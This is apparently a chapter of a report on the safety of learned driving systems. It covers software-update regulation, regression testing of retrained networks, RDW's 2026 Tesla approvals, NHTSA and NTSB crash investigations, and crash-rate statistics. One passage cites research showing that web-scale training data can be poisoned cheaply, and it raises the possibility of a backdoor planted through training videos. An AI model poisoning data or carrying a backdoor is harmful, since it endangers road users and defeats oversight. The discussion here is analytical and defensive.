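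*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that fits more easily into existing practice. Security engineers rate each threat by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs and by how critical the result would be. They pass threats that could hurt people to the ISO 26262 hazard analysis. This helps safety engineers notice attacks, but the method only passes threats from security to safety, and somebody still has to report back the side effects of the countermeasures.

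Both methods were designed for systems in general, or for vehicles with software that engineers could specify. With a learned component, analysts can record that the network "no longer recognises the lane markings", but they need the tests and attack experiments to find out how often a particular reflection or sticker causes this.

### UN Regulation 156 and the software number

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to operate a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker has to determine which cars can take it, which other systems it affects, and whether it changes anything covered by a type approval. The carmaker must also protect the update against tampering and tell the user what it is for and how it changes the car's functions. If installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version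 or enter a safe state.

The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, or "RX software identification number", to keep track of approved software. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so the identifier for a driver control assistance system under Regulation 171 is R171SWIN. It refers to all the software relevant to that approval, which may be spread over several computers. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port, or the carmaker can declare which software versions belong to which approval.

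The carmaker must change the number if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. If the carmaker retrains a network and concludes that the approval needs no extension, the number can stay the same, even if every weight has changed. An authority can find the change in the register of software versions and integrity checks that the carmaker must keep, but someone who reads only the number from the car will not notice it.

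Regulation 156 covers the process for updating software, but it does not set a standard for how well a retrained network must perform. That standard has to come from Regulation 171 or the terms of the particular approval.

### Fast patches and slow tests

Once attackers know about a security flaw, they can exploit it until the carmaker patches it. A retrained driving network has to be tested again, which takes time. If the carmaker ships both in one package, it must either delay the patch or release the network before testing is finished. Separate packages are better, because a patch for the entertainment unit can then go out within days without changing the driving network.

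The separation is never perfect, because software shares processors, memory and power. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release, following false collision warnings and other problems. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk attributed the problems to a power-saving mode interacting with the driving software. A network can malfunction after an update even if nobody has retrained it. A security patch that adds encryption to the computer running the network needs at least a check of timing and load.

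Carmakers can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few cars first. If 700 updated cars each drive 40 km a day, they cover 28,000 km a day. A fault that occurs every 10,000 km will appear about three times on the first day, but one that occurs every 10 million km will take about a year to appear. Gradual release suits a retrained network better than a security patch, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version, find the flaw, and attack the cars that are still waiting for the patch.

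Going back to an earlier version creates a further conflict. Being able to restore the last network that worked is useful for safety, but cars should refuse old software for security reasons, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. A carmaker can avoid this conflict by packaging the old network with the current security patches and signing the combination as a new release. That combination also has to be tested, preferably before it is needed in an emergency.

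### A better network that is worse somewhere

Suppose developers test an old and a new network on the same 100,000 scenes. Errors fall from 2,000 to 1,500, but 600 of the 1,500 are on scenes that the old network got right.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 97,400 | 600 |
| Old network wrong | 1,100 | 900 |

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On 1,700 scenes, exactly one of the two networks is right: the new one on 1,100 and the old one on 600. If both were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 41 scenes, but the difference here is 500. Even so, the new network gets 600 scenes wrong that the old one got right, which the fall in total errors does not show.

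Whether this is acceptable depends on which scenes the network gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the scenes show cyclists at dusk, and the old network got 20 of these wrong while the new one gets 200 wrong. The new network makes ten times as many errors with cyclists at dusk, even though its total error count is 25% lower. A developer who publishes only the total can truthfully report an improvement, but readers will not see the increase in errors on these scenes.

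At Level 2, new errors pose an additional risk because drivers learn from experience where they need to be careful. Someone who has watched the car give way to cyclists for a year has little reason to expect it to stop doing so after an overnight update. Drivers may therefore be less likely to catch the 600 new errors than the 900 old ones.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They reduced these errors by training the new network to stay close to the old one on examples that the old one got right. This method does not eliminate negative flips, and it may preserve behaviour that developers want to remove.

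Developers can also keep a permanent collection of important scenes and test every new version on it. They should set a failure limit for each group of scenes, such as those with children or with cyclists at dusk, and examine individual new failures even if the group's total has improved. Over time, though, they will tune the network to the collection, so the collection also needs fresh scenes that played no part in development. Detecting a rare regression takes many of these. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a network fails in fewer than one in 100,000 scenes of a certain kind, developers must test it on about 300,000 of them without an error.

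### RDW's approvals of November 2026

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, points out that Tesla can release updates in the United States without prior approval. Under the Dutch approval, the Dutch regulator, RDW, must check every software update to the system before its release, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. Two decisions in November 2026 show how this works in practice.

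RDW announced the first changes on 3 November. Tesla Mag (2026) reports that the permitted speed margin fell from 50% to 10%, which lowers the highest possible speed from 195 to 143 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h. The margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW described these as minor changes requested by the manufacturer, and the approval stayed valid under the same conditions. RDW examined how Tesla had implemented the changes and how the system behaved afterwards, and found no adverse effects.

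An update that lowers the car's maximum speed from 50% to 10% above the speed limit can reasonably be called minor. The car could already do almost everything it does under the lower cap, so most of the earlier evidence still applies. The main new question is how the car behaves when the traffic around it is faster, which testers can examine on the road without repeating the whole approval.

Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* dates the second approval to 16 November. The system now warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. If a driver looks away while the system is manoeuvring, it can record a full violation immediately. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that drivers must confirm a higher maximum speed with the scroll wheel and that RDW did not disclose details of further measures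 against misuse. Earlier warnings should catch more inattentive drivers but will probably also produce more false alarms, so the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates need to be measured again.

The update may also have included a much larger change, to the underlying driving model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports comprehensive improvements to the model in *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, but Playtech and UA.News do not mention them. If Tesla retrained the network, regressions could appear in situations unrelated to speed or monitoring.

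RDW tested the second update on its track and on public roads and found no negative or unforeseen consequences. Such tests can find frequent faults but may miss rare ones. If a new network makes one additional serious error every 10,000 km on average, testers who drive 5,000 km have a 61% chance of missing it. To judge how well RDW could have detected a regression, outsiders would need to know how far it drove, which earlier scenarios it repeated, and whether it compared both versions on the same recordings.

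IT之家 also reports that Tesla delivered the new speed margin in update 2026.39.100 without mentioning it in the release notes. This is hard to reconcile with the duty under Regulation 156 to inform users about changed functions, unless Tesla told them another way. A driver used to keeping up with traffic could be surprised when the car suddenly goes slower.

### The exchange about update meetings

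Correspondence that Reuters obtained and published in October 2026 raises doubts about how closely RDW had examined Tesla's update process before the approval. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that when Tesla objected to a meeting on over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and added that it did not "question the quality and process for OTA's".

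A carmaker with a valid certificate under Regulation 156 has already passed an audit of its update process, so RDW may have seen no reason to repeat it. One email also can't show what RDW examined later. But an audited process can still securely deliver a worse network to the intended cars. The technical details matter most here because an authority that has to decide within days whether a change is minor needs to know how Tesla compares a new network with the old one and which regressions would stop a release.

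### Version 15 and "25x"

On 21 November 2026, five days after the second Dutch approval, Tesla began to release version 15 of Full Self-Driving in the United States and announced "25x better handling of safety critical cases". According to the release notes, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces, an upgraded vision encoder improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". The vision encoder is the part of the network that turns images into a compact description.

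"Handling of safety critical cases" and an intervention rate are different claims. The first could refer to a set of difficult scenes that Tesla runs in simulation, whereas the second normally counts how often a driver takes over. Tesla has not published a definition of a critical intervention, and UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that the company did not disclose the absolute data behind the figure. Without the definition and the data, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell from one per 1,000 km to one per 25,000 km, or whether Tesla compared the same roads and drivers.

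An intervention rate also depends on the driver. If *λ* is again the number of dangerous errors per kilometre and *m* the share that drivers miss, they intervene *λ*(1 − *m*) times per kilometre. The rate therefore falls when the software improves, but also when drivers become less watchful. Take an extreme example:

| Per 100,000 km | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 20 |
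| Share that drivers correct | 95% | 19% |
| Interventions | 95 | 3.8 |
| Uncorrected errors | 5 | 16.2 |

Interventions are 25 times rarer, but the number of uncorrected errors has more than tripled. There is no evidence that drivers of version 15 have become so careless. However, the same release makes attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, so Tesla would need to rule out at least part of this effect. It could do this by having reviewers label dangerous errors in recorded drives, whether or not the driver intervened.

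Outsiders could establish little about an earlier claim without the company's data. In 2024, Musk predicted that version 12.4 would drive "5 to 10x" further per intervention. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024) compared figures that owners had submitted to a website. Version 12.3.6 averaged 181 miles between critical disengagements over 24,000 miles, and version 12.5 averaged 331 miles over 1,591 miles. The second average is based on only about five events, so the true value could plausibly be from about 140 to 980 miles, and the data do not establish that 12.5 was better. Electrek acknowledged that the data were extremely limited but still concluded that the claim was "likely nonsense", which is more than such a small sample can support.

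The new encoder matters for safety regardless of what the 25x figure means. Every component that uses its description of the scene now receives different input, so tests of the old version provide little evidence about rare errors in the new one. RDW would have to check the same software before it could reach European cars, and calling the change "minor" would be inaccurate.

Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos, which should help it with unusual scenes but may also give more people a chance to tamper with its training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large collections of web images for $60, by buying expired domains that the collections still linked to. Tesla may select and check its videos much more carefully than those collections were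 checked, and nobody has reported any tampering. But Tesla uses the same encoder in its robotaxis and its humanoid robot, so a backdoor planted through the training videos could affect all three products.

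## Investigations of crashes and defects

A crash can reveal a fault that no tester thought of. Investigators can also use the records it leaves to work out what the car detected, what it did and how the driver reacted, whereas crash statistics can't explain why it happened.

### What the records show

An event data recorder, a small memory unit usually linked to the airbag system, typically stores speed, braking and steering for the last few seconds before an impact. Many cars also keep camera footage and more detailed logs from the driving software. Investigators can inspect the wreck and the road, interview the driver and witnesses, and have the driver's blood tested for alcohol. Those with legal powers can also demand the maker's test results, emails and earlier reports of the same fault.

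Suppose again that a Level 2 car hits a stationary lorry. Different records point to different failures:

| What the records show | What probably failed |
|---|---|
| The lorry is clear on video but missing from the software's list of objects | Perception |
| The list includes the lorry, but the planned path runs into it | Planning |
| Glare washed out the image, and the car gave no warning | The function's knowledge of its own limits |
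| The driver read messages for 20 seconds, and the car gave no warning | Driver monitoring |
| The car warned in good time, and the driver did nothing | The driver |

Several rows often apply to the same crash. With an end-to-end network, investigators may be unable to separate perception from planning.

### From crash reports to a recall

In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in complaints and crash reports. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use. If the office sees a possible defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis when it has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant. Engineers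 then examine the vehicles and the manufacturer's data more closely.

NHTSA may close the case at either stage or press the manufacturer for a recall. It can order one, but manufacturers usually agree first. If the agency doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

A large number of crashes does not necessarily lead to a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes an investigation of a feature that moves a parked Tesla by smartphone. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, but closed the case because most were minor, low-speed collisions and nobody had been hurt.

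### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it upgraded the case in June 2022, it had found 16 such crashes. Fortune (2022) reports that in most of them the car alerted the driver just before impact, and that on average Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash. A log entry showing Autopilot off at the moment of impact would therefore be misleading.

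The investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 | 0 |
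| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case on the first three groups, which totaled 467 crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten seconds. In a wider set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

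NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. The long visibility times support this, since five seconds is normally enough to brake or steer away. But late braking doesn't prove that a driver was looking elsewhere. In the track experiment described earlier, 28% of drivers hit an object while looking at it. Footage of the driver's face could distinguish them from drivers who were reading messages, but a data recorder could not.

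In the frontal crashes, Autopilot did not respond adequately to something in its path, and the driver did not compensate. NHTSA nevertheless found the defect in driver monitoring and the design of the controls. The drivers had crashed despite passing Tesla's attention checks. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off when drivers corrected it, while the competing systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

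The other two groups of crashes involve different failures. On slippery roads, the car let Autopilot stay on in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it. In the other group, drivers accidentally switched off the steering assistance by pulling on the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 crashes in this group that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering assistance switched off, which left drivers little time to notice that the car had stopped steering.

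### The recall and its remedy

Tesla's recall report, which NHTSA published, describes several meetings between October and December 2023. On 5 December, Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 cars, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". The remedy was an over-the-air update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autopilot's steering on and off, added checks on the driver, and suspended drivers from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla's description mentions no improvement in how the car detects obstacles.

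By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three types after the update. The agency also objects that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and asks why Tesla had left related improvements out of the recall.

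Investigators counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. After the update, there were 20 between mid-December and late April, or fewer than five a month. These figures do not establish whether the update worked or failed, because the later count was preliminary, the cars received the update at different times, and nobody has published how far they drove with Autopilot on.

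In a more informative, direct test, NHTSA's test centre covered the driver-facing camera and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to a letter NHTSA sent Tesla in May 2024. This result was preliminary and applied to one condition, but it is important because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of attempting the smallest remedy it could get away with, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports. The opt-in arrangement fits his criticism but doesn't reveal Tesla's motives. Tesla's first answer to NHTSA might have helped settle this, but there is no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to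 Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to October 2026, lists the opening of the query but no outcome.

### Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected accidents to determine their causes. It can recommend changes but cannot order a recall. On 31 March 2026 it met to consider two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) sets out the results.

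On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Newsday reports that a driver who had avoided the Honda told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working. At about 3:20 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia, killing two people. Neither Ford driver tried to brake, and according to WardsAuto, neither car braked automatically.

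The NTSB determined that the driver in the Philadelphia crash failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to misuse of and overreliance on BlueCruise. It found that overreliance also contributed to the San Antonio crash.

Overreliance is harder to prove than alcohol use, which investigators can measure. A drunk driver using a phone at three in the morning might have crashed even without driver assistance. The San Antonio crash is a better test of the board's view, because Ford's own statement mentions alcohol only in the other crash. Yet an unlit car is difficult to see at night. If headlights reveal it at 60 metres, a driver at 110 km/h has about two seconds before reaching it, and stopping at 6 m/s² takes 78 metres even with no reaction time. An attentive driver could still have steered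 around the Honda or reduced the impact, and the witness's escape shows that the collision was avoidable.

In both crashes, the car failed to respond to a stationary vehicle, and driver monitoring failed to ensure that the driver was paying attention. The driver's conduct was also a major cause of the Philadelphia crash. The sensors may have detected the stationary vehicles even though the cars did not brake. Developers often make assistance systems discount stationary objects at high speed, because signs and bridges would otherwise trigger false braking. Engineers need the internal logs to determine whether a failure to brake resulted from this deliberate compromise or from a missed detection.

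The NTSB called for federal performance standards, better detection of distracted drivers, and requirements to record crash data and report crashes automatically. It also asked for changes to Ford's BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers more attentive. The journalist David Shepardson reports that the board had criticised Ford for allowing excessive speeds and for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using the system. In its first response, Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed to the driver's drinking in one crash. That point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to brake. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

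### Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust

It is unclear from the two Ford crashes whether the cars could detect the danger. The same question is central to EA26002, NHTSA's investigation of degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

The case began on 17 October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of four crashes. NHTSA upgraded it on 18 March 2026. By then, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

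Both perception and the function's ability to detect its own limits therefore failed. The second failure matters more for supervision, because a driver who can see through the haze may not realise that the car can't. Suppose glare blinds the camera at 100 km/h, 150 metres before a stationary lorry. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² must start 64 metres before the lorry, which leaves 3.1 seconds. If the driver needs 2.7 seconds to react, the average in the takeover studies, the software has only 0.4 seconds to detect the glare and sound an alert. If the alert comes at 0.4 seconds, a driver who reacts more slowly than average will hit the lorry.

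Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA.

In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than prevention, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. Even by Tesla's account, the update would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

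The low number of crashes, nine among 3.2 million cars, does not rule out a defect. The 3.2 million includes every car with the software, and many of these may seldom drive into heavy glare with FSD on. The nine are also probably an incomplete count. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. For example, a search for recordings labelled "FSD engaged" or "sun glare" will miss a crash if its recording lacks those labels.

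### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. For every relevant crash, NHTSA asks for logs, video, the alerts given, and a reconstruction of what the driver's display showed and which path the software planned. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage.

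Several requests concern two versions of what Tesla calls its "Vision Failsafe". These are apparently learned components, since NHTSA asks how many of the training and test images show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for each version's correct detections, misses and false alarms, and for the threshold that triggers an alert. NHTSA is requesting, after a fatal crash, much of the information that a safety case of the kind AMLAS describes would contain before release.

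The letter also covers a possible conflict between avoiding false alarms and warning in time. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reason and for any studies Tesla did of the effect on drivers. A less insistent alert may annoy drivers less, but drivers watching the road can easily miss one that appears only on a screen. NHTSA also asks whether changes intended to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real problems.

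NHTSA has also asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The contents are not public, and outsiders can't tell from the title whether engineers were recommending radar or describing an old test. Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA wants the test results and a list of the cars that use the technique. Even if the claim is true, better processing of the camera signal can't restore a view that dust has blocked.

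NHTSA also lists public statements that may have misled drivers, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If drivers believed this, the company is partly responsible for their poor supervision.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The engineering analysis has not so far led to a recall.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE25012, in October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million cars with FSD and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into a lane of oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also examining how FSD behaves at railway crossings.

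Most of these reports involve no crash, so regulators can use them to find a weakness before it kills someone. If regulators waited for collisions, they would learn only about the failures that drivers did not correct.

The source of the failure is less clear than in the visibility case. Some owners complained that FSD misidentified the traffic light, which would be a perception error. Others said that it did not stop completely at a red light, in which case the software may have recognised the light but planned the wrong action. Retraining the network on more pictures of traffic lights might fix the first problem but not the second. Digital Trends' timeline shows no upgrade of the case by October 2026.

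### Why no cyberattack appears in the files

None of the published findings in these cases attributes a crash to an attack, and the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no recorded attack directly on a car's onboard AI. Successful attacks on moving cars are therefore probably rare, but the crash files are weak evidence for this because investigators were not looking for attacks. NHTSA's classification of the 956 Autopilot crashes has no category for attacks. In its letter about FSD, NHTSA asked detailed questions about fog and glare but none about tampering.

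Defect investigations also depend on patterns, such as fifty drivers complaining about how their cars handle red lights. A single car misreading an altered sign does not form a pattern, and if its driver was looking at a phone, investigators have an ordinary explanation and little reason to search for another.

Evidence of an attack may be gone by the time investigators look for it. A break-in through the car's network might leave rejected messages or modified software, if the car records them and the attacker does not erase them. Projected images and altered signs may leave even less evidence. To detect such attacks, investigators would need to preserve the original camera images, inspect the scene quickly and run the same software on the images with and without the suspicious pattern.

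The 2015 Jeep recall followed a demonstration by researchers rather than a malicious crash. A demonstration is a better way to learn about a vulnerability than a crash, and it may be the only practical way when an attack would leave no trace.

### Missing drivers and withheld records

Investigators choose crashes because something appears to have gone wrong, so their files contain very few cases in which a driver noticed an error and corrected it. If a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and drivers catch 990, the files may contain only the ten crashes in which the driver reacted too late. Investigators can use these files to establish that a failure happens and how, but not how often drivers prevent it.

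Crash records also depend on how each manufacturer learns of crashes. Tesla's cars need a working antenna and a mobile connection to report a crash, and NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that trigger an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Other manufacturers often rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may learn of more crashes than they do. A high number of reports can therefore result from better data collection or a worse system.

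Investigators also need the manufacturer to interpret its logs. For the 510 Autopilot crashes in the last year of the review, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and obtained video and logs for only some. NHTSA can fine a company that withholds information up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. The fine for a single unanswered request would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum. NHTSA can also go to court, which is probably a more serious threat to a large company.

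The public sees much less than NHTSA does. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the file on FSD and poor visibility were completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. Withholding the account of a fatal crash is harder to justify than keeping a network's design secret. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. A car might stop because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, because its driver had stopped responding, or because a part had broken. Each would call for a different remedy, and outsiders can't tell which one is needed without knowing why the car stopped.

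*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in crashes for which federal records list a system as engaged. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash. In its FSD investigation, NHTSA counts crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. This rightly includes crashes in which the system handed over control at the last moment, but it can also include those in which the driver took over 14 seconds earlier and then made a mistake. Even a system that is on at impact may have nothing to do with the crash, for instance if a lorry runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light. NHTSA set aside 165 of the Autopilot crashes because another vehicle was at fault.

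*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on during a crash in New Jersey. That makes the system a plausible cause, but investigators would still need to know whether it detected the sign and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. It is less certain that driver assistance was on when a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

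The number of deaths "with the system engaged" is not enough on its own to show whether the system affects safety. If drivers use a system for 30% of their driving, under the same conditions as the rest, about 30% of their fatal crashes will happen with it on even if it has no effect on safety.

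## Crash rates in everyday traffic

The crash rate of cars with a driving function is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Judging the function requires comparing this rate with the rate for similar cars without it.

### No incidents in 24 million kilometres

Suppose incidents happen independently, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is

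*P*(none) = e^(−*rn*).

When *rn* is 3, this probability is about 5%. A function with a rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In June 2026, RDW reported 24 million kilometres driven in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Under the rule, such incidents probably happen less than once per 8 million kilometres.

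Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. The Netherlands has somewhat under 700 road deaths a year and very roughly 140 billion kilometres of motor traffic, or about one death per 200 million kilometres. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would produce 0.12 deaths on average, and a system no safer than ordinary traffic would have an 89% chance of causing none. Even a system ten times as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have a 30% chance of causing none. To show with 95% confidence that the system is no deadlier than average traffic, Tesla's customers would have to drive 25 times as far, or 600 million kilometres, without a death.

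The record would be more informative if "relevant" meant a crash that deploys an airbag, because such crashes are much more common. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for the European approval, gives rates for manually driven Teslas in the US and Canada: 0.21 airbag crashes per million miles on highways and 0.75 on all other roads combined. Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* gives the Dutch distance up to 5 June as 23.6 million kilometres, including 16.6 million on motorways. At the North American rates, manual driving over the same mix of roads would produce about 5.5 airbag crashes, and the chance of none would be 0.4%. But European roads are safer. If the Dutch rate is a third of the North American one, the chance of none rises to 16%, and the clean record is weak evidence that the system improves on manual driving.

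Tesla did count three Dutch collisions in this period, all on smaller roads, and claimed 3.5 times fewer collisions than in manual driving. A count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the claim is based on those three, the real factor could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 17. Vasquez also objects that the comparison mixes collision counts with national fatality rates and covers two months of early adopters. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September Tesla was claiming a factor of 4.1 over 102 million kilometres in five countries. The longer distance reduces the role of chance, but the two groups may still not be comparable.

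### How far is far enough?

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

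Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. After *k* events, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±2/√*k* as a fraction of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires data on nearly 100 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving at the American rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

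Tesla's customers now drive that far in about a year. The company reported 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months, a distance over which ordinary traffic at the 2013 rate would have caused about 100 deaths. That is enough to estimate a death rate for the system, but Tesla doesn't publish the number of deaths. The evidence also comes only after millions of people have shared the road with the system, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what developers could show beforehand.

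### What a software change does to earlier distance

All these calculations assume that the rate *r* stays the same. When the developer installs a new network, the old distance is evidence about a different function. One rough way to allow for this is to count only a share *w* of it:

*r* < 3/(*n*_new + *w* · *n*_old).

Suppose the old version covered 24 million kilometres and the new one has covered 2 million, both without an incident. The limit is one incident per 8.7 million kilometres if the old distance counts in full, and one per 670,000 kilometres if it doesn't count at all.

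Engineers cannot calculate *w* from the crash record, so they have to argue for a value based on what changed and on tests that compare both versions. For the lower speed cap that RDW approved in November, *w* is probably close to 1, but for a new vision encoder it could be much lower. Tesla's October figures predate version 15, so they are weak evidence about that version's rare errors.

In a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except how far it has driven without an accident. Nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to think it safe, so he and his colleagues ask how much a car's driving record adds to the confidence its developers already have.

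For example, engineers might consider two possibilities: the function is as safe as average Dutch traffic, or it is ten times as dangerous. If they start out 90% confident in the first, 24 million kilometres without a death raises their confidence to 96%. If they start at 50%, it rises only to 75%. The researcher also warns that the conclusion depends heavily on the starting point. After an update to the function, the engineers need a new starting point, again based on the design arguments and tests.

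### Insurance claims and police reports

Researchers can also compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, did this in 2021 with insurance claims for model-year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMW and Mini cars. HLDI looked mainly at claims for damage to other people's property, the kind of damage typically caused by running into the car in front. It didn't know what kind of road the crashes happened on.

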